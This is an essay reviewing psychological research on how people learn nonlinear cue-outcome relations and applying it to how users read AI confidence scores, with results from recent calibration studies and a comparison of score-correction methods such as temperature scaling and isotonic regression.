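Byun and DeLosh found that people learned quadratic relations more easily when the cues appeared in increasing order than in random order, but the order made no difference for rising lines. Psychologists had taken such effects as a sign that people test rules, since a regular sequence makes a rule easier to check. But in simulations by Busemeyer and colleagues, ordered cues also helped an associative network, which has no rules to test. They reduced the network's average error from .033 to .028 on a falling line and from .044 to .031 on a quadratic relation. Training order is therefore poor evidence for choosing between rules and associations. The order effect is a problem for the Bayesian model, because an ideal learner with perfect memory reaches the same conclusion from the same examples in any order.

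*Learning in a changing environment* reports three experiments in which the relation between cues and outcomes changed during the task. The results of the first two fitted both the associative network and a model that learns one relation for the whole range of cues. The third was designed to distinguish the two models, and its results gave more support to the model that learns one relation. Participants could also describe what they had learned fairly well, which is consistent with Brehmer's use of verbal reports.

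The preference for whole relations in *Learning in a changing environment* may not hold for everyone. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues distinguish people who store the trained examples from people who look for the rule behind them, which would mean that no single account describes all learners. They told the two groups apart by their answers to cues outside the trained range, and found that which group a person belonged to was related to working memory capacity.

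Sometimes people learn more than one relation at once. Lucas and colleagues describe a 2002 study of firefighters, who learned two relations between wind speed, ground slope and the spread of a fire. They used one or the other depending on whether the label described an ordinary forest fire or a "back burn", a fire that crews light to limit later damage. In a 2004 experiment by Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke, the training examples lay on two parallel lines at different heights, with a gap between them. Many people's answers in the gap fell partly on one line and partly on the other. Neither EXAM nor a learner with a single rule would do this, because both give one typical answer for each cue.

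Lucas and colleagues therefore extended their model so that different examples could belong to different relations. This also corrected a serious weakness in its predictions outside the trained range. For the inverted U, the predictions of the original model with all four kinds of relation correlated only .51 with people's average answers, compared with .96 for both the extended model and EXAM. The extended model's result is more impressive than EXAM's because Lucas and colleagues used the same settings for every relation, while EXAM's figures came from adjusting two settings for each one.

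All three accounts have more difficulty explaining why Koh and Meyer's participants began with a power function instead of a straight line. Koh's proposal that people sometimes convert quantities to a logarithmic scale could be added to any of the accounts. Brehmer's strongest rule could be a line on that scale, the network could space its nodes by ratios, and the Bayesian model could apply its initial probabilities to logarithms. But each account would then need a way to predict which scale people will use, and none has one.

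### Where the expectation comes from

Rising lines may simply be common. Lucas and colleagues give examples from physics, where many relations between force, mass, acceleration and distance are linear if other things stay the same. They also point out that objects of the same kind tend to have similar proportions, so taller ones are usually wider. But they doubt that anyone could count how often each kind of relation occurs, because the count would depend on which pairs of quantities people notice, and the people counting would have the same biases as everyone else.

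A habit of copying the cue could produce much of the same behaviour without any belief about the world. The network that repeats the cue, the chains of learners and most of the early experiments all used cues and answers that were easy to match. But Malmi's students gave somewhat rising estimates even for unrelated words and lines, where copying was impossible, which suggests that people also have some expectation of a rising relation.

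The expectation also seems to depend on experience. Labels can change it within a single experiment, and after only 60 trials with a linear cue, Earle's students had trouble learning a nonlinear one. Lucas and colleagues suggest comparing children with adults, and testing whether experience with one set of relations changes what people expect in the next. Björkman's twelve-year-olds already learned rising lines better than falling ones, so studying how the preference develops would require younger children. It would also require cues and answers that children can't easily match, or researchers could mistake copying for an expectation.

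## Feedback and training that help with difficult relations

To predict well from a falling or curved relation, people who start out expecting a rising line must find the right rule and then follow it accurately. Training that helps with one of these steps may not help with the other.

### Knowing the rule and following it

Holzworth reports that two 1972 experiments by Deane, Hammond and Summers, with 100 undergraduates in total, supported using this distinction to analyse performance on nonlinear tasks. In the same year, Hammond and Summers drew on studies of cue learning, clinical judgment and interpersonal conflict to argue that people often perform poorly because they inconsistently apply a rule they already know.

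Under the two explanations, people who have heard the rule and still answer badly should make different errors. In the inverted U used earlier, the correct answer at a cue of 5 is 10. Someone who thinks the curve falls more gently than it does might answer 24, 26 and 25 on three occasions when the cue is 5. Someone who understands the curve but applies it inconsistently might answer 1, 19 and 10. Averaging the answers gives 25 for the first person and the correct 10 for the second. Explaining the curve again could help the first person but probably not the second, who needs a way to carry out the rule, such as a table or plotted curve to read the answers from.

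Users of an AI tool can make a similar check by looking at how they treat answers with the same displayed confidence. Suppose they know the AI is right only 60% of the time when it displays 90%, but they accept some of these answers and check others for no particular reason. A fixed policy, such as checking every answer above a certain level of importance, would help them, but another warning about overconfidence probably wouldn't help much.

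### Why seeing the answers can make things worse

In a 1973 study, Hammond, Summers and Deane gave 30 undergraduates a probabilistic task under three conditions: with outcome feedback after every trial, with information about the properties of the task, or with both. According to Holzworth, people did not need outcome feedback to improve, and those who had the task information did worse when they were also shown the right answers.

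Part of the reason may be that one right answer gives the learner very little information about the shape of a relation. Suppose the inverted U has random error with a standard deviation of 20. At a cue value of 3, the curve gives 50 and the rising line gives 30. An outcome of 42 is 8 below the curve and 12 above the line, so if the errors are normally distributed, it is only about 1.1 times as likely under the curve as under the line. Even without noise, a rising line, a falling line and an inverted U can all pass through a single point. To detect a bend, the learner needs outcomes from at least three parts of the range and has to keep them in mind together.

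Feedback can also disturb people who already know the rule. Suppose a learner correctly believes that the answer at a cue of 3 is 50, but after each outcome moves their next answer for that cue part of the way towards it. The variance of their answers around the correct one will eventually be

variance of the random error × share moved / (2 − share moved)

If a learner moves their answer halfway toward each new outcome, the variance of their answers will be a third of the error variance. When the outcomes have a standard deviation of 20, the answers will have a standard deviation of about 11.5, although the learner could have answered 50 every time. Moving a tenth of the way would reduce the standard deviation of the answers to about 4.6. A researcher would probably see this variation as poor control, even though the learner began with perfect knowledge.

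Some other experiments fit this account, including one from 1973 in which Connolly and Miklausich varied the error in the feedback, so that the reported answer could differ from the true one. Holzworth reports that more error lowered performance, mainly by making people less consistent. Users who decide for themselves whether an AI's answer was right get this kind of faulty feedback whenever they misjudge it.

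In 1971 Brehmer and Lindberg stopped giving feedback to 96 high school students who had learned to make predictions from a single cue, and the students' predictions then correlated more strongly with the cue. Holzworth attributes the change to steeper prediction lines rather than better control. For example, if the cue has a standard deviation of 10 and a student's answers scatter around their line with a standard deviation of 6, raising the slope from 0.8 to 1.2 raises the correlation from .80 to .89 with the same scatter. If 0.8 was the right slope, the steeper line makes the answers too extreme.

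The evidence that outcome feedback adds little to good task information is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. In a 1965 experiment, Todd and Hammond had 72 undergraduates estimate a number on the back of a card from a circle's size and the positions of a chord and a pointer. Some saw the correct number each time, some received information comparing their use of each cue with its validity, and some received both. The comparison helped more than the correct numbers did, and adding the correct numbers to it made no difference. The experiment had more than twice as many participants as the one in which outcome feedback did harm.

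Noise can't fully explain why outcome feedback works poorly. Adelman's *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties* compared it with cognitive feedback, which can describe the task, the person's own use of the cues, and the match between the two. When the content of the task gave no hint about the relation, people did better with cognitive feedback even if the criterion was perfectly predictable. They apparently had trouble working out the rule from correct answers alone.

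Feedback can also harm performance in tasks other than cue learning. The meta-analysis *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. The interventions covered many kinds of task and feedback, so the analysis makes the 1973 result less surprising but doesn't explain it.

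People still need to learn from outcomes when nobody has worked out the relation, or when it may have changed, for example after a developer updates an AI model. A user doing this needs a reliable way to find out which answers were right, and would do better to count the right answers than to react to each one. If the AI is right 80% of the time at some confidence level, the share of right answers in a batch of 25 will typically differ from 80% by about 8 percentage points. In a batch of 100, the difference will typically be about 4 points.

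### Telling people the shape

Earle's three studies, published together in 1973, give the clearest reason to describe a difficult relation to people instead of leaving them to discover it. In one, people could learn a rising line unaided but needed someone to tell them the form of a falling, U-shaped or inverted-U rule. In another, as in Earle's 1970 experiment, people trained on a linear rule needed a partner's help to learn a nonlinear one, but people trained on a nonlinear rule did not need help to learn a linear one.

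In the third study, Holzworth reports that learning with another person was much the same as learning alone unless the other person had something relevant to pass on. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the description rather than from other effects of having a partner, such as making the task less tedious.

Studies of cognitive feedback also suggest that people need information about the task. In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues separated task information from information about the person's own judgments and about how well the two agree. According to Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, the experiment showed that task information is the necessary part. Two older studies had similar results. In 1965, Newton asked people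 to predict school grades from four cues, and the three types of feedback that included the cues' validities improved accuracy. In 1973, Nystedt and Magnusson had 12 experienced students judge other students' achievement from five test results. The judges' predictions were substantially better when they knew the tests' validities, but information about their own use of the tests added nothing.

A validity is a correlation, so it cannot describe the shape of an inverted U. People need a graph or a verbal description instead, as in the experiment by Hammond that Castellan reports.

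Sometimes people need to know only the direction of each cue. Researchers had found that extra feedback often helped when cues and outcomes were quantities, but failed or even hurt when they were categories. Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009) investigated why in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*. In three experiments with categories, they found feedback could help if it let participants infer each cue's direction. Participants then appeared to add the cues up, even though the true relation was not additive.

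Adding the cues together can work quite well in such a task. Suppose a share price is more likely to rise when either of two signs is present, and much more likely when both are. If the four combinations are equally common, the closest additive rule gives the estimates in the last column.

| Signs present | True chance of a rise | Additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 7.5% |
| First only | 30% | 42.5% |
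| Second only | 30% | 42.5% |
| Both | 90% | 77.5% |

Every estimate is wrong by 12.5 percentage points but on the correct side of 50%. Someone who only has to say whether the price will rise does just as well by adding. One of the measures that Weston and colleagues used works similarly. A participant could get a perfect score if their estimates were consistently above 50% for likely rises and below 50% for unlikely ones, however far they were from the true probabilities. People can therefore score well after learning only the directions.

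More practice may not improve learners' performance much further. Weston and colleagues gave one type of feedback over three days, with 240 trials a day. Performance showed slight signs of improvement between sessions, but there was little evidence that it rose above .80, the level participants had reached after 240 trials in the first experiment.

Someone who expects a falling relation to rise would only need to be told that it falls. An inverted U rises and then falls, so they would also need to know where it turns. If an AI's accuracy peaks at a displayed confidence of 80%, for example, users could be told that answers become less reliable above that point. Finding the peak requires plotting accuracy against confidence, using many answers with known outcomes at every confidence level, but users don't have to do this themselves. A developer with the same data could also correct the score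 before displaying it.

In 1970 Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher had 96 undergraduates learn to predict another person's judgments about the growth of underdeveloped countries. Holzworth reports that students learned to do this quite accurately if they first saw a description calculated from the person's actual judgments. Students who saw the person's own account of how they made the judgments did significantly worse, whether the account was in words or numbers. This is a reason to prefer a curve plotted from an AI's checked answers to the AI's own account of when to trust it, although the study tested descriptions of a person's judgments, not an AI's.

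Accurate task information may not overcome a misleading label. In 1971, Miller asked 444 people, most of them first-year students, to predict the examination results of 90 students from a mid-term test, an essay mark and a test of coolness in examinations. These cues had correlations of .48, −.32 and .18 with the results. Miller told everyone these figures but gave some people false labels for the cues. People whose labels conflicted with the figures did worse than people whose labels matched them, except for the statisticians among the participants. The label "confidence" implies that higher scores mean better answers. If an AI's higher scores go with worse answers, users may still trust high scores to some extent, even after someone shows them the curve of accuracy against score.

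### Practice in order

A trainer who can't describe the relation, or wants people to see it for themselves, can arrange the examples to make its shape easier to notice. In Byun's and DeLosh's 1995 experiments, showing the cues in increasing order helped people learn quadratic relations but not rising linear ones. This order also helped with cyclic relations. Busemeyer and colleagues describe the advantage as slight.

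The inverted U shows why order might matter. When cues 1 to 5 come in increasing order, the correct answers are 10, 40, 50, 40 and 10, and the learner sees them rise and then fall. If the cues come in the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the answers are 50, 10, 10, 40 and 40. The first two trials suggest a falling relation and the next two a rising one, so the learner has to rearrange the trials in memory to see the shape. With a rising line and no noise, any two different cues show that the relation is rising, whatever order they come in.

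When people practise with cues in increasing order, low errors are weak evidence that they have learned the curve. If neighbouring cues have similar answers, a person can do fairly well by repeating the last correct answer with a small adjustment. A trainer should mix the cues afterwards and see whether people still do well without feedback.

Experiments on a related method show that practice scores can be badly misleading. In *Effects of Spaced versus Massed Training in Function Learning*, McDaniel, Fadler and Pashler taught undergraduates a V-shaped relation between the amount of one chemical element that an organism on Mars absorbed and the amount of another that it released. The output was lowest, at 10, when the input was 100, and rose by 2.2 for every unit the input was above or below 100. Students predicted the output for 20 inputs between 80 and 120, ten times each, and saw the correct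 output after every prediction.

One group went through all 20 inputs before seeing any of them again. Another alternated between two inputs for ten trials, then moved to a new pair. Both inputs in a pair were always on the same side of the V, which was meant to show students how the output changed with the input on that side. The first experiment also had a group with randomly chosen pairs. Students in the paired groups went through all the pairs, then repeated them. The table shows the average error on the last practice presentation and on a later test without feedback. The test included familiar inputs and new ones inside and outside the trained range.

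| Practice | Error at the end of practice | Error on the test |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs in turn, first experiment | 5.6 | 17.8 |
| Pairs from one side, first experiment | 0.9 | 24.8 |
| Random pairs, first experiment | 1.9 | 29.0 |
| All inputs in turn, second experiment | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| Pairs from one side, second experiment | 0.5 | 25.1 |

The students who did best in practice did worse on the test. They had probably kept the two current answers in mind and repeated them. When the same pairs were presented again halfway through training, these students' errors were nearly as large as they had been the first time. In the first experiment, the group that saw all the inputs in turn had seen most of them more recently when the test began, which could have given it an advantage. So in the second experiment McDaniel and colleagues had that group play Tetris for 11.5 minutes before the test,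 and it still did better.

Even these students had only a rough idea of how the V continued outside the trained range. In the first experiment, their answers there rose by an average of 0.81 per unit on the right, where the true increase was 2.2. On the left, their answers should have fallen by 2.2 per unit but fell by only 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero.

These results are consistent with the benefit of increasing order, because people can't keep repeating the same two answers when the sequence moves steadily through the range. They suggest that a trainer should cover the whole range before returning to any part of it. The best examples also depend on the relation. Removing middle values, as Slovic did, helped people learn a falling line, but it would hide an inverted U because only the low outcomes at both ends would remain.

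Random error makes ordered practice less useful. If the error in each outcome has a standard deviation of 20, the error in the difference between two successive outcomes has a standard deviation of about 28, almost as much as the largest step in the example. Each of an AI's answers is either right or wrong, so moving through the confidence levels one answer at a time would show almost nothing. A trainer would need perhaps 20 answers with known outcomes at each level, or 220 for 11 levels, and would give the number right at each level before moving to the next.

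### Memory aids and displays

Combining scattered examples strains memory, so a record of past trials should help. In *Learning from experience in nonlinear environments*, Soyer and Hogarth (2015) had people estimate the probability of success in a competition, a task that required combining information nonlinearly. Feedback was immediate and accurate, but people who were told only whether they had won, or how they had ranked, showed no evidence of learning. Those who saw the correct probability learned modestly, and a group with a memory aid did substantially better. When the information combined linearly instead, people's estimates became more accurate with practice.

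People who are shown the correct probability don't have to estimate it from wins and losses. If the true chance of winning is 80%, a single result can only be a win or a loss, and a person would need dozens of similar cases to distinguish 80% from 70% with any reliability. People who saw the probability itself improved only modestly, which suggests that they also had difficulty combining the information correctly or remembering earlier cases. Memory was probably part of the problem, since the memory aid helped.

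Paper and pencil may also help, but Earle's 1973 dissertation can't establish this because the students who had them also had different instructions and materials. Tasks also differ in how much they depend on memory. *The role of working memory capacity in multiple-cue probability learning* reports three experiments in which working memory capacity predicted performance on some tasks but was unrelated to it on others.

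As a memory aid, someone using an AI tool could log each answer, its displayed confidence and whether the answer proved right. They could then calculate the share of right answers at each confidence level and plot a calibration curve. Logging only the failures they happened to notice would be of little use, because they can't calculate that share from failures alone.

The way a task presents its cues can also make learning easier. *An investigation of the role of some person and situation variables* (2017) compared graphs with numbers for presenting both cues and feedback. People learned better with graphs, with fewer cues and with greater working memory capacity. Those with greater capacity gained more from graphs than from numbers, so graphs may help least the people who find the task hardest. The study concluded that researchers need to re-examine earlier findings because most came from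 numerical tasks. Malmi found that people missed negative relations between numbers but noticed them in other material, which supports that advice.

In *Unpacking cognitive processes in additive and non-additive multiple-cue tasks*, Collsiöö, Juslin and colleagues compared numbers with words in two experiments. Numbers helped in the additive task but sometimes hurt in the non-additive one. With numbers, people tended to work out what each cue contributed and add the contributions in the additive task, and to rely on memory of similar cases in the non-additive one. With words, they generally relied on memory of similar cases in both.

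In a non-additive task, the effect of one cue can depend on another, so these results don't show how people would read a single confidence score that has a nonlinear relation to accuracy. They also give little support for replacing percentages with words such as "high" and "low". Plotting the curve has better support, because graphs had an advantage in cue learning and Hammond succeeded with graphs of a nonlinear relation. Users would still need to look up each new score on the curve, since seeing it once doesn't guarantee that they will apply it consistently.

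## The shapes of AI calibration curves and the cost of misreading them

Calibration curves for recent AI models mostly rise, so an answer with a higher displayed confidence is more likely to be right. But many of the models are overconfident, and some give nearly every answer a confidence of 90% or more. A curve that rose and then fell would be especially hard for users, who tend to expect a rising line, but there is little good evidence that any single model has such a curve.

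### What the measured curves look like

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models answer 41 finance and insurance questions from a folder of documents. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The table adds up the results for all six models and both conditions.

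| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59% | 27 | 36% | 11% |
| 60–79% | 65 | 72% | 51% |
| 80–89% | 149 | 85% | 63% |
| 90–100% | 1,213 | 97% | 87% |

Accuracy rises with each confidence band. The gap between confidence and accuracy is more than 20 points in each of the lower bands and less than 10 points in the top one. But 83% of the answers are in the top band, so it accounts for about two-thirds of the total overconfidence.

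The models differ a great deal within the top confidence band. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.2 averaged 98.5% confidence there, but 82% of their answers were right. Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 94% confidence, and 93% of their answers were right. Someone who used all six models and treated their scores as one scale would therefore find that accuracy fell as confidence approached 100%, even if each model's own curve kept rising.

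When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol assigned all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%, and 83% were right. With only one point, its calibration curve has no shape. A user could learn to subtract about 15 points from the score, but at this level of detail couldn't use it to tell which answers to check.

These figures probably overstate the overconfidence, because Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some right answers for their wording. A matcher that accepted more ways of writing the same answer changed the marking of 46 answers from wrong to right. Even if all 46 were in the top band, accuracy there would rise only to 91%. A fuller but provisional re-marking had a larger effect. Among wrong answers from the full folder, it lowered the share with a confidence of 80% or more from 72% to about 50%.

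High confidence scores are less reliable on forecasting questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 prediction-market questions about events after their training. Of the forecasts with more than 90% confidence, between 15% and 32% were wrong, depending on the model. Qwen3-235B was wrong about 32% of the time whether the confidence cutoff was 70%, 80% or 90%, so its accuracy was flat above 70%. Kimi K2's error rate rose from 26% above the 70% cutoff to 31% above the 90% cutoff, but with so few questions a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate fell from 25% to 15% between the same cutoffs.

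Other studies also find that the shape varies by model. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6's curve ran close to the diagonal, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was nearly flat, with stated confidence for most answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. They scored the models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would give 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so Gemini's confidence scores would mislead anyone who took them literally.

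The highest confidence scores can also be trustworthy. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) tested models on Brazilian university entrance exams. Accuracy fell steadily as the models reported more uncertainty, and their most confident answers were right more than 90% of the time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of answers. In three sets of results from two of the classifiers, only 19 of 2,577 answers with a confidence of at least 97% were wrong.

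### Bends that come from the measurement

Some published curves change direction only because a confidence band contains very few answers. With the full folder, Fable 5 was right on one of six answers given with confidence below 60%, all five between 60% and 79%, 65% of the 26 between 80% and 89%, and 89% of the 81 above that. This curve rises, falls and rises again. But if the true accuracy in the second band were 65%, all five answers would be right about 12% of the time. Because Sánchez asked each question three times, those five answers might come from only two questions.

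Bands with 20 answers are not much more reliable. If two neighbouring bands of that size both have a true accuracy of 80%, the higher-confidence band will still show accuracy at least 10 points lower than the other more than a quarter of the time. A plot with ten bands has nine neighbouring pairs where a bend like this could appear by chance.

A curve can also mislead when researchers score something other than what the confidence refers to. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the company, model family and exact version of the AI that had written a text, with a single confidence for all three. When Claude Fable 5.2 gave a confidence between 30% and 40%, it named the right company 190 times out of 192. That looks like extreme underconfidence if only the company is scored, but 35% may have been reasonable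 for the exact version.

The accuracy column in one of Nel's tables evidently gives the share of events that happened, not the share of forecasts that were right. It averages 40%, which is the share of questions whose answer was yes, whereas GPT-5.2 was right on 65% of the questions. The column's fall from 49% at a confidence of 70–80% to 34% at 90–100% is therefore no evidence that GPT-5.2 became less accurate as its confidence rose.

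Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) report in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that many of the uncorrected curves they measured were flat or falling in places. Their confidence score was the probability that a model assigned to answering now instead of asking for more information. Users seldom see such a score, so these curves are only indirect evidence about the percentages that models state beside their answers.

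### Describing a curve with two numbers

Researchers often summarise a calibration curve with the linear-in-log-odds model:

log-odds of accuracy = b + w × log-odds of confidence

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 for 50%, about 1.39 for 80%, 2.20 for 90% and 4.60 for 99%. It is negative below 50%, for example about −1.39 for 20%.

Because the log-odds of 50% is zero, b alone sets the accuracy of answers displayed with 50% confidence. Raising b raises the whole curve. The slope, w, sets how quickly accuracy changes with confidence. When b is 0 and w is 1, accuracy equals confidence. The table shows accuracy for other values of b and w.

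| b | w | Confidence 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| −1 | 1 | 27% | 46% | 77% | 97% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | −1 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The scores in the second row are overconfident at every level. In the third row they are too extreme, because accuracy is closer to 50% than confidence is. The fourth row shows a score that carries no information, and the last row shows a reversed score.

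A w above 1 means that scores vary too little. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die and to say how likely the guess was to be close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34% and the true probability was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. A curve through those two points has a w of about 2.3 and a b of about −0.8. The relation was much steeper in Li and Steyvers's experiment. Ignoring rounding, their settings imply a w of 8 and a b of −8 in the overconfident condition, and a w of −8 and a b of 0 in the reversed one.

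The formula also applies to people's own judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer, and w averaged a little under 0.3 before they saw any AI predictions. When they said 90%, the true probability was about 67%.

No values of b and w can produce an inverted U. The log-odds rise with confidence. Multiplying them by a positive w preserves that direction, and multiplying by a negative w reverses it everywhere. Adding b only shifts the result up or down, and converting it back to a probability doesn't change its direction. The curve therefore rises throughout, falls throughout or, if w is zero, stays level. Making it rise and then fall would require adding another term, such as a negative multiple of the squared log-odds.

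The formula can't produce a plateau at 80% either. If w is positive, predicted accuracy approaches 100% as confidence does, however small w is. A displayed confidence of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace it with a slightly lower value, and their choice affects the estimate of w. Given only the relevant documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 99.9% confidence and got 85% of its answers right. If b is 0, treating its answers as 99% confident gives a w of 0.38, and treating them as 99.9% confident gives 0.25.

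### When the shape changes a decision

Suppose an AI's accuracy rises and then falls as its confidence increases, as in the invented example below. A user who is right 70% of the time without the AI must decide when to rely on it instead. For simplicity, the example assumes the user is equally accurate at every level of AI confidence, though in practice questions that are hard for the AI may also be hard for the user.

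| AI confidence | AI accuracy | Best straight line | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 59% | User |
| 60% | 62% | 63% | User |
| 70% | 74% | 67% | AI |
| 80% | 82% | 71% | AI |
| 90% | 80% | 75% | AI |
| 100% | 66% | 79% | User |

If all six confidence levels are equally common, users do best by relying on the AI only at 70%, 80% and 90%, and are then right 74.3% of the time. If they use a single cutoff, the best one is 70%, and they are right 73.7% of the time. A user who believes the straight line expects 79% accuracy at the top level, which is 13 points too high. This user relies on the AI from 80% upward and is right 73.0% of the time.

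The linear-in-log-odds model describes the example no better. With 100% replaced by 99%, a least-squares fit on the log-odds scale gives a b of 0.71 and a w of 0.09. The fitted curve is almost flat, rising from 67% at a confidence of 50% to 75% at 99%, and shows neither the peak nor the drop.

The losses are small because the misleading scores are rare. Relying on the AI when its score is 100% lowers the user's accuracy by 4 points on a sixth of the cases, or about 0.7 points overall. But real models often give most of their answers very high scores. If half of all cases have a score of 100% and the rest are spread evenly over the other levels, the best rule yields 72.6% accuracy and the best cutoff yields 70.6%, which is barely better than ignoring the AI.

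A straight line does even worse in this second case. The best-fitting line is nearly flat and predicts that the AI will be right 70.2% of the time at 100% confidence and less than 70% of the time at every other score. A user who followed it would rely on the AI only at 100%, the one high score where the AI does worse than the user, and would be right 68% of the time, less often than when working alone.

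How much the fall matters also depends on how good the user is. The next table returns to six equally common levels.

| User's accuracy alone | Best rule | Accuracy with it | Best cutoff | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | AI from 60% up | 70.7% | 60% | 70.7% |
| 70% | AI at 70%, 80% and 90% | 74.3% | 70% | 73.7% |
| 78% | AI at 80% and 90% | 79.0% | Never use the AI | 78.0% |

The weakest user loses nothing by using a cutoff, because even the AI's worst high-confidence answers are better than the user's own. For the strongest user, a cutoff that includes the good answers at 80% and 90% also includes the bad ones at 100%, which lower the user's accuracy by more than the good ones raise it. That user would do better to ignore the AI, even though it could have helped on a third of the cases. A bend in the calibration curve changes the decision only if it takes the AI's accuracy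 back across the level the user needs.

A plateau is much less harmful. If accuracy stays at 80% from a confidence of 80% upward, the 70% user can accept the AI's answer whenever its confidence is at least 70% and be right 75.7% of the time, and no other rule does better. A user who takes a displayed 100% literally is 20 points too optimistic, but this doesn't change whose answer to choose. The error matters if the user needs 90% accuracy before skipping a check, because even answers scored at 100% are right only 80% of the time.

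### Correcting the score before users see it

A developer who has measured the curve can spare users the work of learning it. The simplest method is to sort past answers into bins by confidence and display each bin's observed accuracy instead of the original score. In the example, an original score of 100% would appear as 66%, and 80% would appear as 82%. If the measurements are right, accuracy then rises in a straight line with the displayed score, and users can get the best possible result of 74.3% just by relying on the AI whenever that score exceeds 70%.

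Other methods make smoother corrections but can't always change the order of the scores. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that the neural networks of the time were overconfident and proposed temperature scaling. For a classifier with two classes, this divides the log-odds of the score by a positive number, the temperature. It is the linear-in-log-odds formula with b fixed at 0 and w equal to 1 divided by the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes scores less extreme but keeps them in the same order, so temperature scaling can't undo a reversal. With more than two classes it can change the order somewhat, because each score also depends on how the classifier spreads the remaining probability.

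Isotonic regression fits the closest curve that never falls. Where observed accuracy drops, it averages neighbouring levels until the drop disappears. The table compares the scores users would see in the example under each method.

| Original score | Observed accuracy of bin | Temperature of 2 | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 62% | 55% | 62% |
| 70% | 74% | 60% | 74% |
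| 80% | 82% | 67% | 76% |
| 90% | 80% | 75% | 76% |
| 100% | 66% | 100% | 76% |

With temperature scaling, the user would rely on the AI at original scores of 90% and 100% and be right 71.0% of the time. A different temperature would move the cutoff but could never raise the user's accuracy above 73.7%, which is what the best cutoff achieves. Isotonic regression also achieves 73.7%. The 76% it displays is an accurate average for the three top levels, but it doesn't show that one of them is much worse than the others.

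Platt scaling fits both b and w. If accuracy falls throughout the scale, it can fit a negative w and reverse the order of the scores, but it can't repair a curve that changes direction partway. Li and colleagues tried it on the diagnosis of patients admitted with one of four abdominal diseases. For Kimi K2.6, Platt scaling cut the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124. The probability that a case the model got right had a higher score than one it got wrong stayed at 0.686, because the order of the scores had not changed. Retraining the model to predict its own success rate raised that probability to 0.844 and cut the Brier score to 0.105. Correction can bring scores closer to the model's actual accuracy, but making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones takes new information or training.

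Well-calibrated scores may not be best for every purpose. In the study of white blood cells, the classifier was right 94% of the time, but its probabilities were too cautious. The researchers showed some of the 300 participants these probabilities, others a corrected version, and the rest only the predicted category. When participants later made their own estimates without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. They had learned to avoid extreme probabilities. A cautious display may therefore be worth considering for teaching people, but the study doesn't show that it helps them decide when to rely on the AI.

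### How much data a correction needs

A developer needs past answers with known outcomes, all from the same model, prompt and kind of case, with enough in every bin. In the example, accuracy falls from 80% at 90% confidence to 66% at 100% confidence. With about 80 answers at each level, that difference would be twice its typical random error. But the decision depends on whether 66% is below the user's own 70%, and establishing that equally firmly would take about 560 answers at 100% confidence, even if the developer knew the user's accuracy exactly.

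Some bins fill slowly. In Sánchez's study, only 27 of the 1,454 answers with a numerical confidence were below 60%. At that rate, a developer would need about 5,400 answers to get 100 below 60%.

Wider bins collect enough answers sooner but can hide a bend in the curve. If the developer in the example merged 90% and 100%, the combined accuracy would be 73%, and the user with the 70% threshold would rely on both. Narrow bins with few answers can show bends that are due to chance, and replacing scores with their observed accuracy would carry those bends into the display. A developer can guard against this by making the correction from one set of answers and testing it on another.

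### When the model or the cases change

A correction made for one model can be badly wrong for another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models tested in June 2026 with a group tested in July. In June, Llama 4 Maverick's average confidence was 87.5% and its accuracy 58.3%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. Subtracting 29 points from every score would have been about right on average for Llama 4 Maverick, but would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look far less reliable than it was. Newer models are not always better calibrated, either. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worse calibrated than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

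A correction can fail just as badly when the model stays the same but the cases change. Michael and colleagues found that models were generally overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test and underconfident on science questions. A correction based on the logic questions would lower confidence on the science questions, where it was already too low. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found a similar problem within one task. After temperature scaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for one classifier in Portuguese was 4.5 points overall but 31.2 points on requests about dates and times. A separate correction for each kind of case would help, but each needs enough answers to fill its own bins.

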